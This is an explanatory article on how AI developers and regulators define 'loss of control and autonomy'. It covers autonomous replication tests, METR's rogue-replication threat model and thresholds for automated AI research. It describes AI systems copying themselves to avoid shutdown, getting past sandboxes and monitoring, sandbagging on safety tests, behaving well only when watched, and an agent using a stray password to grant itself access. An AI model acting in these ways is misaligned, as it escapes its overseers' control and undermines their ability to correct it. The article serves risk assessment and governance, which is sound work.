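# Loss of control and autonomy as a category of dangerous AI capability: how it is defined

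## What is this category, and how does it differ from other AI dangers?

Loss of control and autonomy is one of a handful of categories that AI developers, lawmakers and scientific bodies use to track severe dangers from advanced AI. It covers the possibility that a system acts in ways its developers and users did not authorise, and that people then cannot correct or stop it. Most of the neighbouring categories concern people who do harm with a model's help, such as by building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. The category has no settled name, and all or part of it appears in different documents as autonomous replication, automated AI research, self-improvement, misalignment or loss of control.

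The category took shape in company policies before it reached the law. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. It tied levels of capability to the protections each level would need. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that policies of this kind later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

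### How a safety framework uses a category

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, what thresholds it sets for them, and what it does when a model reaches one. In these frameworks, a dangerous capability is an ability that could let a model cause severe harm or help someone else cause it.

Defining a category of dangerous capability starts with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe, such as someone with basic laboratory training using a chatbot to produce a known pathogen. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes working backwards from such paths to the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. OpenAI also filters the candidates. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a category the closest tracking only if the path to harm is plausible, the capability is measurable, the harm is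 severe, the risk is new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and the damage is either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The next element is a threshold, the level of ability at which the path becomes possible. OpenAI uses two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" when it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known threat. "Critical" is for new kinds of danger.

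Evaluators cannot test for the catastrophe itself, so they use proxies such as question sets, simulated tasks and expert red-teaming. They try to draw out the model's best performance, because a weak test would make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI also reports that it has classified models as above a threshold only because it could not rule that out. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its real ones, so that a model does not cross a real threshold unnoticed between assessments.

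Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, some to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and others to limit or monitor what the model does in use. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High threshold. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires them during development, and it commits to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

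In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that Astra, a then unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said this had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment during training. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level.

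### When the model is the actor

For weapons and cyberattack, evaluators usually measure uplift, which is how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it. OpenAI's baseline is a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. In the policy that METR excerpts, Microsoft grades weapons risk by whom the model helps, from PhD-level experts down to people with little skill, and by how much. Researchers can also test uplift experimentally by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't.

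A model might copy itself onto a rented server and keep running after its developer has tried to switch it off. Evaluators need to know whether the model could do this and whether it would. They cannot answer either question by comparing a wrongdoer's performance with and without the model's help, because the model is not helping one.

This contrast is somewhat oversimplified. OpenAI measures AI research automation partly against what its own researchers could do in 2024, a human baseline, though one for the speed of research rather than for harm. Its most serious biological and cyber thresholds include models that work without human intervention, so misuse categories also cover models acting alone. A person may also trigger autonomous replication, since OpenAI's description of it covers a model that acts on explicit instruction as well as one that acts on its own initiative. The category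 therefore includes models with no human wrongdoer behind them, but is not limited to them.

Still, the difference affects where developers need safeguards and which ones they use. Against a malicious user, a developer can ban the account, check identities or train the model to refuse. These measures do little about a model already writing code inside the developer's own company. Google therefore asks for deployment safeguards against misuse only when a model goes to outside users, but for machine learning research and misalignment it extends them to "high-risk internal deployments", such as building internal security infrastructure. Its safeguards for these two risks include alignment training, auditing, monitoring, and limits on what the model can access.

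Loss of control can also weaken the defences against every other category of danger. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get past its sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and its monitoring, and so weaken the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. OpenAI lists this concern under cybersecurity, a sign that the categories overlap.

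### Four terms and one file-deleting agent

Much of the disagreement over definitions comes from four words that people don't clearly distinguish in everyday speech. Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a model that can use software tools and carry out many steps in a row) to tidy a shared drive and gives it permission to delete files.

The agent's **capability** is what it can do at its best. In this case, it is whether the agent could find and wipe every copy of the company's accounts, including backups, if an evaluator directly asked it to and gave it good tools and several attempts.

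An AI system's **propensity** is what it tends to do in given conditions. For example, a system told only to free up some disk space might delete only temporary files, or it might also delete the accounts one time in fifty. Evaluators mostly learn about capability by asking for the behaviour, and about propensity by watching whether the system does it unasked.

The permission to delete is an **affordance**, which is a tool, access right or resource in the agent's surroundings that lets it act on the world. An administrator's password in an unprotected file would be another, even if nobody meant the agent to have it.

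The **outcome** is the state of affairs afterwards. The accounts are gone and nobody can restore them.

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. If the company withdraws the permission, the agent is just as capable and perhaps just as inclined to overreach, but the files are safer. If the company keeps backups on a separate system, the same agent with the same permission and bad habit causes someone only an afternoon of extra work. An outcome always depends partly on things outside the model, so testing the model alone can't determine it.

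Regulators have adopted these terms. Providers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its Code of Practice, under which they are expected to look beyond capabilities when they identify risks. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) as an example of a propensity, and the degree of human oversight as an example of an affordance. Google also considers capabilities, propensities and affordances when it identifies risks.

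"Autonomy" is an especially confusing term because people use it for both an ability and a permission. The ability is how long and how well an agent can work without direction. OpenAI uses the word this way in "Long-range Autonomy", its name for carrying out a long sequence of actions without a human directing them. The permission is how much the company lets the agent do before somebody checks. For example, a person might approve every deletion, or might only skim a log once a week. A manager can quickly change the permission, but this doesn't change the ability, which comes from training.

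An agent's abilities and permissions can be mismatched in either direction. A clumsy agent with sweeping permissions can wipe a drive by accident, while a very able agent with read-only access might find a stray password and use it to grant itself full access. The second case is much closer to what worries people about this category, because some capabilities let an agent gain new affordances, and permissions limit an agent only as long as it can't expand them.

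### Where the split between "can" and "would" comes from

In the testing of advanced AI, the distinction between capability and propensity goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023). Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers ask separately to what extent a model is capable of causing extreme harm and to what extent it has the propensity to do so. They called tests of capability "dangerous capability evaluations" and tests of propensity "alignment evaluations". The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes, which probably helps explain why their vocabulary spread.

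Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities. These include cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and persuasion, as well as three whose names resemble early versions of those used today. "Self-proliferation" covers breaking out of a local computing environment, earning money, and using that money to rent computers and run other AI systems. "AI development" covers building new AI systems or improving existing ones. "Situational awareness" means that a model can identify itself as a model and tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use. Shevlane and colleagues point out that most of the listed capabilities are useful for attack, whereas situational awareness would help a misaligned system evade human oversight. In discussing security, they count the model itself as a possible threat actor, alongside insiders and outside attackers.

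As a rule of thumb, they also suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Evidence of good behaviour can count later. Some developers' frameworks still work in roughly that order. Google considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of its capability levels, since the model should lack what the harmful scenarios require. If a model does reach one, Google considers evidence about its propensities when deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

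One reason to put capability first is that propensity is much harder to establish. A model may state in conversation that it has no objection to being shut down, but Shevlane and colleagues observe that this is little evidence of how it would behave given a real opportunity to preserve itself. A model that recognises a test could also behave well only while it is being tested. Capability tests can fail too. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance, so earlier tests had underestimated it. But this kind of error is at least known to be an underestimate, and more effort tends to reduce it. Good behaviour in tests, however extensive, does not give the same assurance about conditions that nobody thought to try.

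The split does not always hold in practice. OpenAI describes sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real conditions, as an "ability and propensity". The 2023 proposal by Shevlane and colleagues leaves out harm from models that do important tasks incompetently, so the example of the clumsy agent and the ruined drive falls outside its scope.

### Who uses which name

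The names vary even within single companies. OpenAI used to track "Model Autonomy", which it split into three categories in April 2025: AI Self-improvement, Long-range Autonomy, and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. It tracks the first closely but classed the other two as research categories because it judged their threat models immature. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the governance framework it had written to meet California's law and the EU Code, which uses the Code's heading, "loss of control". The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, but its labels may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

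Google DeepMind moved the other way in April 2026, when it folded a separate, exploratory misalignment category into its category for machine learning research. Anthropic's wording is also subject to change. The name that METR recorded in December 2025 comes from version 2.2 of the policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has reached version 3.4.

Eight of the twelve company policies in METR's comparison include a category for loss of control or autonomy, or a closely related one, such as Microsoft's "Advanced Autonomy" and Amazon's "Automated AI R&D". Meta, G42 and Cohere have no such category, and NVIDIA treats a system's level of autonomy as one factor in sorting risks.

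Outside the companies, "loss of control" is the more common phrase. The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio write for governments, uses it. California's SB 53 includes a model evading control in its definition of catastrophic risk, but doesn't give the category a title.

| Who | Name in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI Self-improvement; Long-range Autonomy; Autonomous Replication and Adaptation; for regulators, loss of control |
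| Anthropic | Autonomous AI Research and Development (version 2.2, as listed by METR) |
| Google DeepMind | ML R&D and Misalignment (Google) |
| xAI | Loss of control (METR) |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control (CSET) |
| International AI Safety Report | Loss of control |
| California (SB 53) | No category name; a model "evading the control" of its developer or user |

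## What is autonomous replication and adaptation, and how is it tested?

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is a model's ability to obtain resources, run copies of itself and adjust to obstacles without human help. Evaluators were testing for it before any developer had published a safety framework. In early 2023, OpenAI gave a team at the Alignment Research Center access to GPT-4 before its release to test whether the model could gather resources and keep itself running. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) that the early versions were ineffective at this. The team, then called ARC Evals, became METR later that year.

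Kinniment and colleagues (2023) at ARC Evals described the idea of autonomous replication and adaptation, and a first set of tests for it, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four simple agents by connecting language models to tools, and gave them 12 tasks of the kind a replicating model would have to handle. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones.

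Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models without additional tests partway through training. They also expected that further training could make the existing models much more competent agents, even if the training had nothing to do with replication.

They gave two reasons for measuring ARA. A system with this ability could have wide and unpredictable effects, and it would also be much harder to establish the limits of its abilities. A safety test covers a model with particular tools and restrictions, but a copy running where its developer can't reach it may acquire tools that no evaluator gave it, and the developer can't withdraw them.

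### The parts of the ability

ARA is a bundle of abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others.

A replicating model needs resources, mainly money and computing power. Large models run on expensive hardware, so a copy soon stops running if it can't pay for hardware or take it from someone else.

The model also has to copy itself, which means getting its weights onto another machine and running them there. This is harder if the developer keeps the weights secret, because the model has to get them past the developer's security. An open-weight model can download its own weights, since they are public.

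Persistence is the ability to keep running for a long time. A copy has to recover without human help whenever it crashes, loses an account or attracts the attention of the company whose servers it uses.

Adaptation is the ability to deal with obstacles nobody planned for. This is the main difference between ARA and an ordinary computer worm. Worms have copied themselves between machines since the 1980s, but each follows a fixed program. Defenders can often stop a worm by closing the security hole it relies on, but a model that can adapt might find another way to spread.

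### How replication entered the first safety frameworks

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made replication one of the tests for whether a model needed stricter protections. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model would reach the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous capabilities. For the second condition, Anthropic looked for early signs of self-replication, which it defined as a 50% overall success rate on a list of autonomy tasks.

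OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, had a category called "model autonomy", with four levels from low to critical. A model would count as high if it could reliably survive and replicate under human direction with minimal supervision, and as critical if it could do so profitably in the outside world with minimal instruction. A model could also reach either level through skill at AI research, so the category combined two quite different dangers. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that still scored high after safeguards, and not to develop one further if it still scored critical.

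The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, similarly set its autonomy threshold at a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. By mid-2024, three leading developers had each included replication in a threshold that had consequences if a model reached it.

### Why two research groups reached opposite verdicts

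In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, which tested agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The Llama agent replicated itself in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. Both models were weaker than the flagship models of OpenAI and Google. Pan and colleagues pointed out that the two companies had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for those flagship models.

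Four months later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a much more reassuring conclusion. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black and colleagues tested five leading models and found that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models were improving quickly.

The two groups defined success differently. Pan and colleagues required a live, separate copy of the system. The model was already running on a machine they had set up, with access to its own files, and they told it to replicate. It didn't have to earn money, rent a server or get past a developer's security. They also ran scenarios in which a system used replication to avoid a shutdown or to create a chain of copies, but they set up the environment for these too.

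Black and colleagues divided replication into four stages: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, setting up copies on new computing power, and persisting there. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to cover these stages. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but on the hardest version of only 9. Models could rent computing power from cloud providers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass identity checks at financial and cloud companies and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

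The scores also need careful interpretation, because Black and colleagues gave a model ten attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt worked. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. Allowing ten attempts is a sensible way to look for the limits of an ability, but it is less informative about whether a model could get through a long sequence of steps where a mistake might expose it.

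A model can also score well on each stage and still have a low chance of completing all of them. Suppose replication takes four stages and a model gets one try at each. If it has a 60% chance of passing each stage, its chance of passing all four is about 13%. At 90% per stage, the chance rises to about 66%. Real attempts would be messier, since a model could retry some steps and one failure might make the next more likely. But the example shows why a result for the copying stage alone isn't enough to determine whether a model is capable of ARA.

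The Fudan result is still good evidence that these systems could carry out the copying stage when the files and hardware were at hand, which is a realistic starting point for an open-weight model. Whether it crosses a "red line" depends on how the line is defined. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Fudan agents copied themselves without assistance, but they had approval, since the researchers had asked for the copy. The result would not have met the thresholds in the early company frameworks, which required a model to survive as well as copy itself.

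### What later tests found

In 2025, Pan and colleagues extended their work to 32 AI systems and reported that 11 could replicate themselves. Some of those 11 used models with as few as 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Copies of a small model could spread more easily because they need much less money and hardware to run.

Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The tests took place in controlled, simplified settings, and AISI considered models still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The 60% figure is therefore not the probability that a model could escape and sustain itself.

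The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which Shanghai AI Laboratory developed with the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, uses two lines instead of one. The yellow line gives early warning, and the red line marks risks that developers should not tolerate. Under the framework, a model in the green zone, below the yellow line, can go into routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

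When the laboratory applied this scale in July 2025, it placed most models in the green zone for self-replication, some reasoning models in the yellow, and none past the red line. Within eight months, two groups in the same city had therefore used the phrase "red line" for self-replication and reached different answers on overlapping generations of models.

Researchers at the laboratory also studied propensity, which earlier tests had mostly not measured because they told the model to replicate. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents ordinary operational work, such as balancing the load on a computer service, where creating some copies could be a legitimate part of the job. They measured how far the agents went beyond what the task needed. Under operational pressure, more than half of the 21 models tested showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled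 replication. These agents already had permission to create copies, so the study provides evidence about whether models overuse that permission, but little evidence about whether they would try to escape. In February 2026, the laboratory added a scenario with limited resources to its risk assessment.

Most of these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models are considerably more capable, so the older results are best read as a minimum for what current systems can do.

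### What has to happen after a model copies itself

Passing every stage of RepliBench would not in itself harm anyone. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (2024) of METR considered what else would have to happen before a replicating model caused harm. "Rogue" here means that no person controls the agents.

In Clymer, Wijk and Barnes's account, a capable model first has to end up outside anyone's control, for example because someone steals its weights or a developer releases them openly. The rogue copies then need enough income to buy more computing power, and they have to withstand attempts by companies and governments to shut them down. If they manage this, they may form a large population, which would then have to use its resources in a way that causes serious harm. The researchers found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large.

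Growing from a few copies to many is hard. If a copy lasts 30 days on average before it runs out of money or someone shuts it down, it has to set up more than one working replacement in that time for the population to grow. Better models would raise the number of replacements per copy, while stricter identity checks and faster detection would lower it. Testing the model can reveal only part of this, because the rest depends on cloud providers, payment companies and the police.

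A group of copies of a model that does paid work and spends the proceeds on servers would be alarming, and probably illegal, but it might not injure anyone. To cause a catastrophe, the copies would also need a means of doing so, and many of the obvious ones, such as biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, already have their own categories in safety frameworks. Replication would make those dangers worse, mainly because people could no longer switch the model off.

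### How developers moved replication down the list

Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three developers changed their approach. Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a "checkpoint" for general autonomous ability, which prompts further evaluation but does not automatically require stronger protections. Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy threshold when it revised its framework in February 2025. OpenAI changed its approach on 15 April, in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and explained its reasoning in the most detail.

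Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides dangerous capabilities into "tracked" and "research" categories. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the change, describes tracked categories as established areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also reduced its four capability levels to two, dropping low and medium because it did not use them in its practical work.

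For a tracked category, OpenAI follows a set procedure before it deploys a new frontier model. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If the model has reached the threshold, a second report covers the safeguards. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

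OpenAI commits to less for research categories. It undertakes to develop threat models for them, work on better measurements and publish summaries of its findings where feasible, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews each category periodically. Replication is now a research category, along with long-range autonomy, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A risk is measurable if evaluators have, or can build, tests that closely follow the potential for harm.

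OpenAI says the threat model for replication is not yet mature enough, but does not say which of the five criteria replication fails. By contrast, it describes self-improvement as a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk, and self-improvement has its own evaluations.

Replication probably falls short on measurability, and perhaps on plausibility. OpenAI explains that some research categories need more threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others matter only because they could weaken existing safeguards. Replication fits the first group better, because OpenAI defines it as causing severe harm directly. The disagreement between the Fudan and AISI results also suggests that evaluators had not settled what a good test would measure. Replication seems to meet the last two criteria better. No software in 2021 could adapt in the way ARA requires, and a dispersed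 population of copies might be very hard to remove.

OpenAI's definition makes the severity criterion harder to meet. It covers a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal acts that together amount to severe harm. The model must do all this without using any capability from another tracked category. A model that paid for its copies by hacking at a level OpenAI already tracks would come under cybersecurity instead. That leaves only models that do vast damage by other means, such as ordinary fraud, a narrower danger than most people would expect from the name.

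| Definition or test | Resources | Copying | Persistence | Adaptation | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes | No |
| Pan and colleagues, main test | No | Yes | No | Only as needed to make the copy | No |
| RepliBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately | No |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the name only | Yes |

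Under the 2023 framework, a model that could survive and replicate with little supervision would have scored high on autonomy, and OpenAI could not have deployed it without lowering that score. In version 2, the only listed response to replication is to make it a tracked category. OpenAI does not specify what level of ability would trigger this.

A model's ability to replicate can still affect a decision indirectly. When OpenAI has to show that a model over some other threshold is safe from misalignment, it may argue that the model can't carry out the harmful tasks on its own, or that the system's design denies the model the access it would need to persist. Evidence that the model could replicate would weaken the first argument and make the second much more important.

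Writing about persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its framework, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that "You need to be tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems." The same objection applies here. A company that waits until a danger is well understood before tracking it may start preparing too late, and a danger with no precedent is likely to be poorly understood for some time.

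OpenAI has a reasonable case, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. A poor test could trigger burdensome safeguards for the wrong models or clear a dangerous one. OpenAI also kept replication under review, which it did not do for persuasion within this framework. But its case would be more convincing if it had stated what evidence would lead it to start tracking replication. Without that, it is hard to know whether AISI's rising scores count, though one might expect them to.

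OpenAI's later framework for regulators sets out three tiers for loss of control, none of which mentions replication by name. The closest is a top-tier example of a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity despite active countermeasures. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement.

OpenAI may soon replace version 2 of its framework. It announced a rewrite in August 2026 because, according to Constantin, the framework mostly dates from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI had said in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical threshold. Astra has since reached one, but by early October OpenAI had not published a replacement, and replication remained a research category.

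## When does automated AI research count as dangerous?

When OpenAI split "model autonomy" into three parts in 2025, it continued to closely monitor only AI self-improvement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have thresholds for the same danger under other names. All three companies are concerned with automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering needed to build better AI systems. If each generation of models helps people build the next one sooner, new dangers could appear faster than anyone can test for them.

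People often call the extreme case recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how extreme it has to be. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without any human intervention. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* requires only that AI help train later systems so effectively that progress sharply accelerates. Similarly, some of the companies' thresholds concern how much of the researchers' work a model could take over, and others concern how much faster progress has become.

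### The thresholds at three companies

OpenAI rates a model High if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The baseline is what those researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI treats this level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and the only safeguard it lists is stronger security. By this point, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at the next level.

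A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. These levels date from April 2025, and OpenAI's planned rewrite may change them.

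Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic counts automated AI research as dangerous if it meets either of two tests. The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models could stand in for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The doubling test requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" that overall AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate. Anthropic compares the rate with two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

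Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates as a result. Google does not put a number on "substantially". A model reaches the automation level if it could do everything that "any team of researchers at Google" does to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable total cost.

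| Threshold | What has to be true | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help worth a strong engineer for every researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could do all the research staff's work for up to five times the cost | Security research, full logging, alignment assessments, outside review |
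| Anthropic, doubling | Twice the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation, with more acceleration likely | The same |
| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress | Security level 3, and a safety case for risky uses |
| Google, automation | The model can do the work of "any team" at comparable cost | Security level 4, and a safety case for risky uses |

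The security levels come from a scale by RAND, an American research organisation. A safety case is a written argument, open to review, that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google requires one before it releases such a model to outside users or uses it internally for work such as automating machine learning research, but not before it develops the model further.

Anthropic's response is less strict than OpenAI's commitment to halt development at Critical. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic must delay development only in certain competitive situations. For example, it would have to delay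 if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a comparable model, but Anthropic could not yet make a strong argument that it had contained the risk. It may still choose to pause in other circumstances.

### What Anthropic's clarifications changed

In March 2025, Anthropic separated a lower threshold for research automation, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, from the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but said confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the old text two weeks later. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

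Version 3.0 described acceleration as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the improvement in capabilities.

This sets a considerably higher bar. If AI tools let every researcher design twice as many experiments, but the laboratory has the same number of chips to run them on, many of those experiments wait in a queue. The researchers are more productive by one measure, but the models don't improve twice as fast.

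In version 3.4, Anthropic considered a less obvious case, in which a laboratory is running out of easy ideas and its progress would halve without AI tools. With them, progress continues at the old rate, so AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel out the speed-up from AI. It intends the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admits that this has been difficult to put into practice.

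The decision makes sense if the worry is that progress will outrun safety testing, but less so if the worry is that people will stop understanding how their models are built. In the imagined laboratory, AI systems might be doing a large share of the research and staff might be losing track of it, even though the pace looks ordinary.

### A laboratory at two and a half times its old pace

Doubling the rate of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Anthropic illustrates it with "effective scale-up", which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. If a laboratory triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, the effective scale-up for that year is 3 × 3, or 9-fold.

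At double its normal rate, a laboratory makes two years of progress in one. Each year of normal progress multiplies the total by 9, so the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold. In general, a laboratory progressing at *r* times its normal rate has a yearly scale-up of 9 to the power *r*. This is 243-fold at 2.5 times the normal rate and about 59,000-fold at 5 times, the pace in OpenAI's lagging indicator. Few people would expect a laboratory to keep that up for a year, but OpenAI requires only several months. Three months at 5 times the normal rate would give about a 16-fold scale-up, nearly double the normal yearly figure.

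A laboratory that has reached 2.5 times its normal rate, mainly because its researchers use AI, passes the numerical part of Anthropic's doubling test. Meeting the whole test depends on whether further acceleration seems likely. The laboratory has also very probably reached Google's acceleration level, since it would be hard to argue that a 2.5-fold increase isn't substantial.

The laboratory has not met OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical. If a generation of improvement took 20 weeks in 2024, it now takes 8, and the indicator would require 4. The laboratory has probably passed the High threshold, because giving every researcher an extra engineer would be unlikely to speed up overall progress this much. The pace alone doesn't show whether it has met the thresholds for replacing staff, because people might still be doing essential work that no model can do.

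The cause of the speed-up also matters. If the laboratory had reached the same pace by buying more chips and hiring more people, it would not meet Anthropic's doubling test or Google's acceleration level.

Suppose another laboratory has 1,000 researchers in teams of ten, and its model can replace only the team that prepares training data, doing all of that team's work for about the same money. This model clearly doesn't meet Anthropic's replacement test. It probably doesn't reach OpenAI's High level either, because the other 990 researchers may get little help from it.

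Google's automation level is harder to apply because "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean that a model must be able to replace every team, or only at least one, in which case this model has already reached the level. The first reading is more natural and fits better with Google's warning that models at this level might quickly lead to much more powerful ones. But the ambiguity matters because Google recommends exceptional security at this level, even if that substantially hinders innovation.

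| Threshold | Laboratory at 2.5 times its normal rate because of AI | Model that can replace one team |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Probably crossed | Probably not crossed |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not crossed on speed | Probably not crossed |
| Anthropic, replacement | Cannot tell from the pace | Not crossed |
| Anthropic, doubling | Crossed if more acceleration seems likely | Crossed only if overall progress doubles |
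| Google, acceleration | Very probably crossed | Crossed only if its use substantially speeds up progress |
| Google, automation | Cannot tell from the pace | Depends on the meaning of "any team" |

Because of cost, AI systems can also meet one company's threshold but not another's. If a laboratory spent $1 billion a year on its researchers and AI systems could do all their work for $4 billion, the systems would meet Anthropic's replacement test. They probably wouldn't reach Google's automation level, which requires comparable cost, because they would be four times as expensive.

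### Measuring a laboratory instead of a model

Several of these thresholds depend on how a model has been used rather than on its abilities. Google's acceleration level, for example, requires that a model "has been used to accelerate" research. If one laboratory uses a model in all its research and another leaves an identical copy idle, only the first laboratory's copy can reach that level. Both copies would get the same result on Anthropic's replacement test, because that test concerns what the model could do.

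OpenAI's lagging indicator also records events, and OpenAI's High level depends on the model's actual impact. Anthropic's doubling test can use either a record or a forecast. The clearest thresholds for ability are Anthropic's replacement test, Google's automation level and OpenAI's superhuman research agent.

Until people have worked with a model, a developer can't use its record of speeding up research to show that it isn't dangerous. Google addresses this by using both tests and information about its own progress. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into machine learning research than it does, so its own experience is a fair guide to what its models can achieve. For weapons, by contrast, it has to allow for attackers who try much harder than its testers did.

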